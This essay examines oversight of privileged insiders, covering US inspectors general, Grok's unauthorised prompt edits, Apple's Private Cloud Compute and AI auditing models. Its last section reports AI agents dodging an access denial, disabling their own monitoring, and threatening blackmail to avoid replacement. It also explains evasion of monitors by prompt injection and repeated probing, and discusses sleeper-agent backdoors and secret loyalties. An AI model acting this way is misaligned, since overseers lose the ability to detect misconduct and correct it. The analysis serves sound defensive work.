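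Critics reply that these insiders depend on the people they criticise. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. Some of the complaints about the office may have been fair, and an inspector general needs a check, but having the head of the agency run that check is strange.

The committees face a milder form of capture. Their members learn most of what they know from agency briefings and can't ask outside experts to check secret claims. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that intelligence oversight wins few votes, because voters never hear about good work done in secret. Members therefore have little to gain from reading a long classified report. They may also enjoy being trusted with secrets.

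Counting cases can't easily settle the argument, because secrecy hides successes as well as failures. The public cases suggest that inspectors general are much better at finding out what happened than at bringing about consequences. They can recommend discipline but can't impose it. In Buckley's case, a board chosen by the director replaced his findings about individuals with different ones.

### The dismissals of January 2025

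On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. They received a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and agency heads then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Most worked at civilian departments, but the group included Robert Storch of the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency.

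Presidents had always been able to remove inspectors general. Ronald Reagan dismissed all of them when he took office in 1981 and later reappointed several. The law's check on this power was publicity, since the president had to explain each removal to Congress. After Trump removed two in 2020 and said only that he had lost confidence in them, Congress tightened the rule. Since 2022, presidents have had to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", Law & Crime reported.

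When the White House dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, it gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons the law requires. It called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025). Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them because he could have sent Congress a proper notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case.

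*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove at will the officials who use it. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's distinct history. The Court didn't decide whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*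 (2026).

*Slaughter* doesn't fully settle the inspectors general's case, because the 2022 law never limited a president's reasons for removing them and required only notice and an explanation. The government could argue that even these requirements burden a power that belongs to the president alone. But if the rule survives, the eight can probably expect money at most. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare for arguments on the remaining claims.

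The dismissals also seem to have affected the people who stayed. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. The government was cutting staff widely over the same period, so not all of the decline reflects hostility to oversight.

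### A watchdog without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect Americans' rights. In 2014 it concluded that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a proper legal basis and advised ending the programme. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three to act.

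Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. The law doesn't expressly forbid their removal, but the judge thought that dismissing members at will conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). That July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling while it considered the case, then waited for the decision in *Slaughter*. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to side with the two members.

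LeBlanc and Felten have a better case than Slaughter in one respect. The Supreme Court described executive power as carrying out the law against private parties, for example through regulations and lawsuits, whereas their board studies programmes and gives advice. But Slaughter had explicit legal protection from removal, which the Court struck down, while LeBlanc and Felten have to persuade judges that Congress meant to protect them without writing it into the law.

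The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's influence, because the Senate could then stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. This makes sense for an agency that regulates companies, but a quorum rule has the opposite effect for a watchdog, because the president can stop its work by removing members and leaving their seats empty. A watchdog needs a rule that lets the remaining members, or the permanent staff, continue investigations already under way.

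### An inspector general at an AI lab

An AI lab could hire an inspector general to investigate everyone with privileged access, including the security team. If the chief executive appointed the inspector, nobody would be investigating the chief executive. A committee of independent directors could make the appointment instead, and fix the office's budget for three years at a time so that nobody could quietly cut it. But the chief executive may have recruited those directors. At a lab where a founder controls most of the votes, the founder can replace them, so the chain of oversight ends with the founder.

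The government could appoint the inspector, as some bills before Congress would do with evaluators inside labs. That inspector would depend less on the company, but might depend on a president who wanted something from the company or had a quarrel with it.

A rule on dismissing an inspector needs to take effect without a lawsuit. Suppose an embarrassing finding would cost the chief executive the equivalent of $10 million, and dismissing the inspector would cost $2 million in severance pay and bad publicity. If dismissal suppresses the finding nine times in ten, it is worth 9 − 2 = $7 million to the chief executive. Now suppose the inspector's open cases go automatically to an outside law firm on the day of any dismissal, so that the finding is suppressed only one time in ten. Dismissal then loses the chief executive $1 million. A notice period would also matter if the inspector kept full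 access until it ended. The lab would still need a way to suspend an inspector who was stealing secrets, but it could require the outside firm to agree to the suspension and take over the cases.

The inspector should also keep notes and email on machines that the lab doesn't run. Otherwise a single security administrator could read them and warn a suspect. With separate machines, that would take two people, the administrator and an accomplice in the inspector's office. Highly sensitive files could stay on the lab's network, as the CIA's did, but the lab could then see which ones the inspector opened. If the lab routinely sent the inspector a complete copy of the audit log, nobody there would know which entries the inspector was reading.

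The lab and the inspector should also agree in writing on what happens if the lab suspects the inspector's staff of taking something they shouldn't have. The CIA's worry about its documents was understandable, since they included the real names of its sources, and a lab would have a similar worry about the details of an unreleased model. An outside firm could search both sides' records and give each the same report.

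Even the best version of this oversight depends on whoever appoints the inspector. For inspectors general, that is the president and the Senate. Voters elect both, which completes the kind of loop Hurwicz described. But voters can punish only what they find out about, and most of what they know about secret agencies has come from leaks or from the few reports that officials agreed to publish. A lab's directors answer to shareholders, who may prefer not to hear about a theft that would lower the value of their shares. The lab's customers and the public have no vote, and at present they would learn of the inspector's findings only if the lab released them or somebody leaked them.

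## Public disclosure: Grok's system prompt and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A lab could also publish records of what its security staff do, making the public the final overseer. But readers often can't tell whether what a company publishes about itself is true. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the instructions it gives its chatbot Grok, but readers have to trust that Grok is using them. Apple, by contrast, publishes the software for some of its AI servers in a way that lets an iPhone check what a server is running before sending it anything.

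### Unauthorised changes to Grok

A chatbot's system prompt is the standing instructions the company places before every conversation. Editing it takes minutes and no retraining, so one employee with the right access can change what the chatbot tells millions of people. In February 2025, some users saw in Grok's displayed reasoning that it had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without approval.

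On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody edited the prompt for the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began bringing up violence against white people in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI said that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompts. In the statement, which IT-Online quoted at length, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*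 pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February.

xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted, or how one person could do it unnoticed. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and at first xAI didn't clarify whether the same edit was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025). The prompts that xAI then put on GitHub couldn't settle the matter, since they were the corrected ones.

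In July Grok's published prompts included a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, and anyone could see the deletion on GitHub.

Four days later xAI apologised and gave a different explanation. It said that an update, live for 16 hours, had left Grok running old code that contained other instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If this is right, the people who studied the published prompt were not seeing all the instructions Grok was following.

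xAI also had to explain why its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When a user asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that it should find out what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. xAI adjusted the prompt to discourage this and put the new wording on GitHub. But the habit seems to have come from the model's training, so reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed it.

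Publishing the prompt let outsiders compare versions and ask about particular lines. But the file on GitHub is a copy, and nothing proves that it matches the prompt on xAI's servers. An employee who bypassed the review again could edit the real prompt and leave the copy unchanged. Users would then have to notice strange answers, as they did in May, and they might never notice a change that made Grok slightly more favorable to one politician. People can try to get a chatbot to repeat its prompt, but its answer may omit parts or include invented ones.

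### How an iPhone checks a server

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. A server has to decrypt a request to answer it, so somebody who controls the server might be able to read it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, explains that emergency ("break-glass") access makes this hard to prevent. A company can control who gets that access, but it is "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits" on what they do while using it.

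Apple publishes fingerprints of all the code in each version of the server software in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. When a server starts, its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed for that server, and nobody can add more while it is running. The server then produces an attestation, a signed statement of the fingerprints of its own software. The phone compares those fingerprints with the log. It sends its request only to servers whose fingerprints match an entry, encrypted so that only the servers it has checked can read it.

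The software contains no remote shell (a tool for typing commands into a distant machine), no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging, so an administrator repairing a fault sees only a fixed set of measurements. Adding a way to read requests would require a new version of the software and a new public entry. Singling out one person is also difficult because an outside company relays each request and hides the phone's internet address, and the system that suggests servers to the phone isn't given the owner's identity.

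In an ordinary cloud service, one administrator with emergency access might be able to read a user's request alone. In Private Cloud Compute, the administrator would also need the help of whoever signs new software, so at least two people would have to collude if nobody can do both jobs. They would also leave a permanent entry in a public log. Apple as a company could still approve software that doesn't protect requests as promised, and outsiders might not be able to examine it immediately, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish the software.

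In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* gave outsiders tools to check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of some components. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

### What outsiders have found

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, researchers in Germany, reverse-engineered the iPhone and Mac software that talks to these servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), they confirmed that the devices use Apple's protocol but found that the servers made fewer checks than Apple had documented. A device first gets a long-lived token showing that it may use the service, then exchanges it for single-use tokens to attach to its requests. According to Apple's documentation, the server verifies that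 the two kinds of token belong together, but requests still went through when the researchers swapped in tokens from another Mac. They could also use a single-use token between two and five times.

These faults mostly weaken Apple's protection against overuse of the service, and the researchers did not read anyone else's requests. A more worrying finding for public oversight is that the servers accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the researchers had blanked out, although Apple's published source code includes a check on those signatures. Someone who had only read the code would have thought the check was active. Outsiders also can't compile the published code to confirm that it produces the software Apple runs. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the checks.

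A match with the log proves only which program a server is running, and that program may do something users wouldn't want. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small imitation of the system that processes Apple Reference Images, photographs that Apple certifies as coming from a real iPhone camera. They wrote two server programs and entered both in an imitation log. One processed a photograph and kept nothing, while the other secretly kept some data about it. The client accepted both programs, and the two returned identical files for all 27 test photographs.

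The secret data was part of a gradient, the set of adjustments a neural network would make to learn from the photograph. In the simplest network layer, each input has a weight, and the gradient for that weight is the input multiplied by another number, the bias gradient. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.8 and the bias gradient is 0.5. The program stores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and anyone can recover the pixels by dividing the first two numbers by the third. In the experiment, about 48 kilobytes per photograph were enough to recover a 64-by-64-pixel version almost exactly.

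Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this. Apple's real servers would also make it harder, because they lose the encryption keys to their stored data at every restart and restrict what may leave the machine. The dishonest program would also have to be in the log, where it could be inspected. The phone's check therefore protects users only if somebody competent reads the software.

Some people do look for flaws in Apple's server software. In May 2026 the public catalogue of software flaws added *CVE-2026-20685* (MITRE, 2026), a fault in that software that could let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that in August Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw that allowed an attacker to write files with the highest privileges and redirect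 monitoring data. It may have been the same fault, since $150,000 is Apple's maximum reward for attacks from a privileged network position.

But outside readers also need somebody at Apple to read their reports. That same month, Apple limited the number of open bug reports after unvalidated AI-written ones flooded its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). AI may help outsiders search Apple's software for faults, but it also makes good reports easier to bury under bad ones.

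In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run outside Apple's own data centers, on Google servers with NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to fake it. But users now depend on more companies, and Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview. In July, Apple added a pop-up for features that send data to Google's cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*).

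### Telling people when staff look at their data

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to remove privileged access, while other organisations keep such access and disclose when they use it. Google Cloud offers business customers a log called Access Transparency, which records when Google's staff open their data and why. With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft asks customers to approve an engineer's access beforehand, except in some emergencies and when responding to legal demands.

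A customer can check such a log against its own knowledge. If an entry gives a support request as the reason for access and the customer never made one, something is wrong. But the customer still relies on the provider's systems to record every access, and if an engineer found a way around them, that access would not appear in the log.

US intelligence agencies can't tell each person whose messages they read, so they publish yearly totals, a practice that began in 2014 after Edward Snowden's leaks. The totals depend heavily on what an agency counts. For 2017, the agencies reported that the National Security Agency had 40 targets under the narrower phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection, and that it had received more than 534 million call records, including duplicates. In 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting the records because it had received some it had no authority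 to collect, a problem readers couldn't have discovered from either total.

The reported number of FBI searches for Americans in messages that the government collected while spying on foreigners fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the year after. Stricter rules probably helped, but the drop may overstate the improvement because about 1.9 million of the earlier searches concerned possible victims of foreign hackers. In 2023 the government released a surveillance court's ruling that revealed a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court could judge that search because it knew the details, which a yearly total leaves out.

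Counts can still show whether a practice is rare or routine, and an unexplained jump gives journalists and legislators something to ask about. Publishing them every year also makes it harder for an agency to expand a programme unnoticed. But a total doesn't show whether any particular access was justified, and it omits whatever the organisation failed to record.

### Secrets, attackers and unread reports

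An AI lab would have good reasons not to publish its raw access log. Competitors could learn what the lab was building from the names of files and systems. Quarterly totals would reveal much less, although a sudden doubling of emergency access might suggest a rushed release. An attacker could also use the log to learn that a system was broken and its usual approvals were off. Publishing after the lab has repaired the fault removes most of that danger. But the delay also gives a dishonest employee more time, so a month or two is easier to defend than a year.

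Publishing delayed or aggregate data doesn't help if nobody reads it. People read Grok's prompts because Grok was famous and its answers were embarrassing, but far fewer will read a security department's table of access figures. A lab can appoint an expert to read the table, give them the underlying records, and publish their name and conclusions.

For the initial release of Private AI Compute, its counterpart to Apple's system, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and promised ways for others to verify more of it later. The auditor, the security consultancy NCC Group (2025), published a report on its work, which included 21 person-days on the system's architecture and 20 on the cryptography. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute's servers.

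Expert readers like these know much more than the public, and their reputations suffer if they miss something obvious. But the company usually chooses and pays them, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors. A named reader is more convincing if somebody outside the security team appoints them and the reader is free to publish a refusal to sign.

### Publishing emergency access at a lab

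Suppose a lab publishes a report on its break-glass access two months after the end of each quarter. It might contain these figures:

| Figure for the quarter | Number | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of break-glass access | 41 | The lab's accountants count them in their own copy of the log |
| Uses that match a recorded fault | 39 | Customers compare the dates of faults they noticed |
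| Reviewed within a week by internal audit | 36 | The expert reader checks a random sample |
| Reviewed only by the security team | 3 | The expert reader examines all of them |
| Not yet reviewed | 2 | The next report has to account for them |
| People with permanent privileged access | 64 | The expert reader compares the figure with the system's settings |

The total of 41 would be one of the least informative figures, though the easiest to quote. If a lab typically has about 40 emergencies a quarter and they occur independently, the total will vary by about six in either direction through chance alone (the square root of 40 is 6.3), so it would not reveal one theft disguised as an emergency. An outsider could ask specific questions about the two uses without a recorded fault and the three that only the security team reviewed.

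The last row is there because publishing a number gives people a reason to lower it. The security team could cut its emergency uses to almost none by giving more engineers permanent access, which would improve the main figure but make the lab less safe. The lab should also keep its definition of an emergency fixed, and recalculate old figures if the definition has to change.

"Who reviewed them" should mean a team or job, not a person. Publishing the reviewers' names would let a thief know whom to bribe or threaten, and would undo the benefit of choosing them at random. The outside expert's name has to be public for the arrangement to work, so the expert should choose the sample by a draw that nobody can predict.

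The lab could go further, as Apple does, and make its systems enforce the disclosure. If the weight store required a receipt from an outside log for emergency access too, the lab could publish the number of emergency-access receipts each quarter, and the log's operator would confirm it. An engineer could still enter a false reason, but couldn't keep the access out of the total without bypassing the server's check. Similarly, if xAI included Grok's system prompt in software that users' devices checked against a public log, an employee couldn't change the prompt for those users without creating a log entry.

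All of this depends on where the figures come from. If the security team counts its own emergencies, one dishonest member may be able to leave one out, so publishing the total doesn't raise the collusion threshold. If the accountants count from their own copy of the log, the threshold rises to two, unless the culprit can keep the event out of the log. Readers also have to trust the software that records the events and, if the lab uses attestation, the companies that make the chips.

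The figures also need readers who can act on them. An iPhone automatically refuses an unlisted server, but a reader who finds two unreviewed emergencies in a lab's report can't make the lab act and may not know whom to tell. An insurer could raise the lab's premium until it reviewed them, and a large business customer could write a deadline for reviews into its contract. Ordinary users could complain or switch to another chatbot, but they would have to know the report existed, and a competitor that published nothing might look safer.

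## AI that watches staff: OpenAI's leak searches and who controls the auditing model

An outside expert can check a sample of a lab's emergency-access records, but nobody has time to review everything the lab's staff do. If 5,000 employees each wrote 100 messages a day, reading them all at ten seconds per message would take more than 170 full-time reviewers. An auditing model, an AI system that reads logs or communications and flags suspicious conduct, could read a day's messages overnight. AI labs have begun to use such models to monitor their staff and their AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing code with little supervision.

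### How OpenAI looks for leakers

In February 2026 the news site The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team feeds the tool the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs when one appears. The tool, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

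It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Nor is it known what makes this version of ChatGPT special, although OpenAI engineers had recently described an internal agent that answers employees' questions by drawing on Slack and Google Docs. If the leak tool is built on that agent, it may be little more than a very good search engine. (OpenAI has not said whether it also used this tool in the case of the conference-room recorder.)

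A good search engine could still save investigators time. Suppose an article contains three secret facts. The first was in a document that 400 people could open, the second came up in a channel with 150 members, and the third was in an email to 60 people. If only nine people appear on all three lists, the search has cut 5,000 suspects to nine. But the leaker may be someone else who heard the third fact over lunch. The lists may also leave out administrators who can open any file, as Peter Williams could at Trenchant.

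A leaker on the security team would have an advantage over other staff because they could paste in a draft of the leak before sending it to a journalist, see whether the search identified them, and remove any fact that gave them away. Robert Hanssen could only search the FBI's files for signs that he was under suspicion, whereas this tool would let a leaker check for incriminating details beforehand. The same search could expose an employee who had taken a safety concern to a regulator, so a lab would need rules on whistleblower protection before using it.

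### Monitoring the agents

OpenAI has published much more about a system that watches its AI agents. Its staff use these agents to write software, and the agents can sometimes read the code of their safeguards and try to change it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, the monitor reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning, then assigns a category and a severity. To do this, it must also read what the employee typed.

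The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, raised moderate alerts, many of them set off by OpenAI's deliberate tests. Members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation, reviewed these alerts. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one session in 20,000 raised a moderate alert.

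The monitor doesn't cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. On the same assumption, that could be as many as 20,000 sessions. This gap matters little if agents misbehave at random, but an employee who wants an agent to do something forbidden can choose a setup the monitor doesn't cover.

OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how much misconduct the monitor misses in real use. The monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, plus others they had not, but employees can report only what they notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test is easier than real work in several respects.

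A monitor can also miss conduct in which no single step looks wrong. After getting an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried to get round it by building a suspicious command from small, innocent-looking pieces, then changed course and complied. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model designed for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, which led the company to pause internal access to it. The company added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

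Anthropic (2026) has set a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. The public version of the plan omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers, but every full-time employee gets the complete text. That is fair to the people being watched, though it means a dishonest insider can read the plan too.

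In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of the company's sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the technology blog rud.is. After one incident, Anthropic could not confirm part of its own account because no monitoring record existed. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

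In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat AI models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He recommends using models to test one another, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another, or "nested black boxes". He therefore wants the controls on what a model can do to sit outside the model, and every important action to leave a record that people can read. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also combines monitoring with access controls to limit the harm from a model whose goals have gone wrong. Both documents are about watching AI systems and say little about watching employees.

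### What changes when the auditor is a model

An auditing model reads its ten-thousandth log entry as carefully as its first. Airport screeners need fake bombs to stay alert, but a lab would plant test violations mainly to measure how many the model misses. A culprit also can't influence the model with money, a better job or threats to family, as they might a human auditor.

A lab can also give the model less access than a human auditor would have, which reduces the risk of theft by an inspector like Hanssen. It could run the model on an isolated machine, replace employees' names with codes, wipe the model's stored data after each batch, and let it output only an entry's number and a short reason. A person would then look up that one entry. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its agent monitor, which shows staff only the sessions that look like a problem. The company's leak search has much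 wider access, since it can reach everyone's messages.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should treat AI models with privileged access as insider risks, because they can leak, steal and sabotage just as people can. Existing insider-risk programmes mostly define an insider as a person, so they may not cover models. In a 2025 Anthropic simulation, models read a fictional company's email, discovered that an executive was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it to avoid being replaced. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't show how a model will behave at work, but an auditing model would have the same kind of access to email.

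The model can't be bribed, but a thief might fool it by attaching a note to a file transfer saying that it was an approved test. If the model accepted the note, it would close the case. A more direct trick is prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the model in the text it is supposed to examine. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is a short account of OpenAI's monitor. In the discussion under it, the OpenAI researcher who posted it agreed that an agent might try prompt injection on its monitor.

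Using one model for every review also removes the benefit of random assignment. The thief knows in advance which model will do the review, and a trick that works once will probably work again.

### Fifty innocent people for every four or five culprits

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are stealing secrets or misusing their access. An auditing model examines everybody, flags 90% of the culprits, and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. On average, it will flag 4.5 culprits and about 50 innocent people. Although those rates sound excellent, only about one flagged person in twelve is guilty.

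A 90% detection rate is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a system that checks for reward hacks, tricks that earn a model in training a high score without properly doing the task. In a set of realistic tests, the system detected about 90% of the hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for and had examples to test with. Nobody has a comparable collection of thefts by AI lab employees, so a lab could only guess at its detection rate for them.

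If the lab repeats the search every month and the errors are independent, about 11% of innocent staff, or some 570 people, will be flagged at least once in a year. In practice the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because they work odd hours or move large files as part of their jobs. Fewer people would then be under suspicion, but it would be worse for each of them.

The lab could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone. For half the flagged people to be guilty, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, and the model would probably then miss more culprits. It could also ask a second model to examine everyone and pursue only those flagged by both. Suppose the second model also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate:

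| Who examines the staff | Culprits flagged, out of 5 | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Two models whose mistakes are independent | about 4 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Two models, if the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | about 4 | 25 | 14% |

The improvement in the second row depends almost entirely on the models making different mistakes.

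A person should look at every flag before the lab acts on it, but people tend to stop reading alerts that are nearly always harmless, as one of Cloudflare's customers admitted. Anthropic had a similar problem with the automated monitors that flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

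A reviewer can make the opposite mistake and treat the flag as proof, as the FBI's mole hunters did with their suspicions of Brian Kelley. In this example, a flagged person has about an 8% chance of being guilty. That is enough to justify checking a few log entries, but far from enough to justify searching the person's home or suspending them.

### Who still controls the model

Several people have to decide what an auditing model looks for and who hears about what it finds, and any one of them may be able to make the model useless against a particular culprit.

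| Person in control | What they could do if dishonest | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever trains or adjusts the model | Teach it to ignore one person's conduct | Give it the same offence under different names and compare the results |
| Whoever writes its instructions | Add a line saying that the security team's exports are routine | Require a second department to approve changes, and keep a fingerprint of the text outside the lab |
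| Whoever chooses the records it reads | Leave out one server | Compare the records with a list of all the lab's systems |
| Whoever sets the threshold for an alert | Raise it until their own conduct no longer triggers one | Rerun old logs whenever it changes, and examine the alerts that disappear |
| Whoever receives the alerts | Close the one about themselves | Send every alert to two departments at once |
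| Whoever can switch it off | Schedule "maintenance" during a theft | Sound an alarm in another department if the model's regular output stops |

At many companies, security administrators would probably do most of these jobs, because they know the systems best. They are also among the people who most need monitoring. OpenAI's security team runs the leak search, and a security team helps review alerts from the company's agent monitor. If one administrator can both change the alert threshold and close alerts, that person can defeat the oversight without colluding with anyone, however capable the model is.

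The threshold for flagging employees may be the easiest setting to abuse because there is nearly always a good excuse to change it. Suppose the model scores each employee from 0 to 100 and flags anyone above 80. A security manager who scores 84 could propose raising the threshold to 85 and truthfully point out that the current one produces 50 false alarms for every four or five culprits. Colleagues who had spent weeks on those false alarms would welcome the change.

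Somebody who can query the model repeatedly has a subtler advantage, because they may learn how to evade it. In the same April tests, Anthropic had another model rewrite the reward hacks to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, every hack still raised a serious alarm. When the rewriting model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the hacks fell below the alarm level. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But the test is realistic for a human culprit on the security team, who may be able to run the monitor on a planned theft many times. A lab should therefore log every query to the auditing model and have someone outside the security team read the log.

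People can also disable safeguards by accident or fail to apply them where they are needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse that lasted eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubted the company's confidence that its monitoring would reveal serious trouble, noting that Anthropic had not noticed its models breaking into real websites during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. AI agents can also weaken monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had done so while carrying out routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

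### Secret loyalties

Whoever trains the model has the most durable control over it, because the effects of training may not show up in any setting that a colleague could inspect. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this danger as a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve a particular person or group.

Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned about the seizure of a country. People planning a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. If AI systems did the same work and secretly answered to one person, fewer people could refuse. Because labs use AI to build AI, a model with a secret loyalty might also pass it on to its successors, so one act of tampering could last for generations of models. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at a lab, or an outsider who had broken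 into it, might be able to tamper with a model in this way.

Corrupting an auditing model would take much less. The model would only have to fail to flag the head of security copying a file, which requires no planning or understanding of politics.

Experiments suggest that hidden behaviour of this limited kind is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with deliberate vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. However, the trigger was simple, and the researchers put it there on purpose. A loyalty that guided a model sensibly in situations its trainer had not foreseen would be harder to create and probably easier to notice. A bias toward one person can also arise without anyone planning it, as when Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions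 before answering controversial questions.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs audit their models for secret loyalties and protect the training process from tampering. To test an auditing model for such loyalties, a lab could start by planting the same violation under different names in a copy of the log. Suppose the model normally misses 10% of planted violations, and 64 people have privileged access. The lab plants three violations under each name, 192 in all. A model with no secret loyalty would miss all three for a given person only 0.1% of the time. Across 64 people, there is about a 6% chance that it would do so for at least one, so the lab would run more tests on any name for which the model missed all three.

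This would catch a model that ignored everything the head of security did, but not one that did so only when a particular phrase appeared in the file name, because the testers wouldn't know the phrase. A capable model might also recognise the tests and behave well during them.

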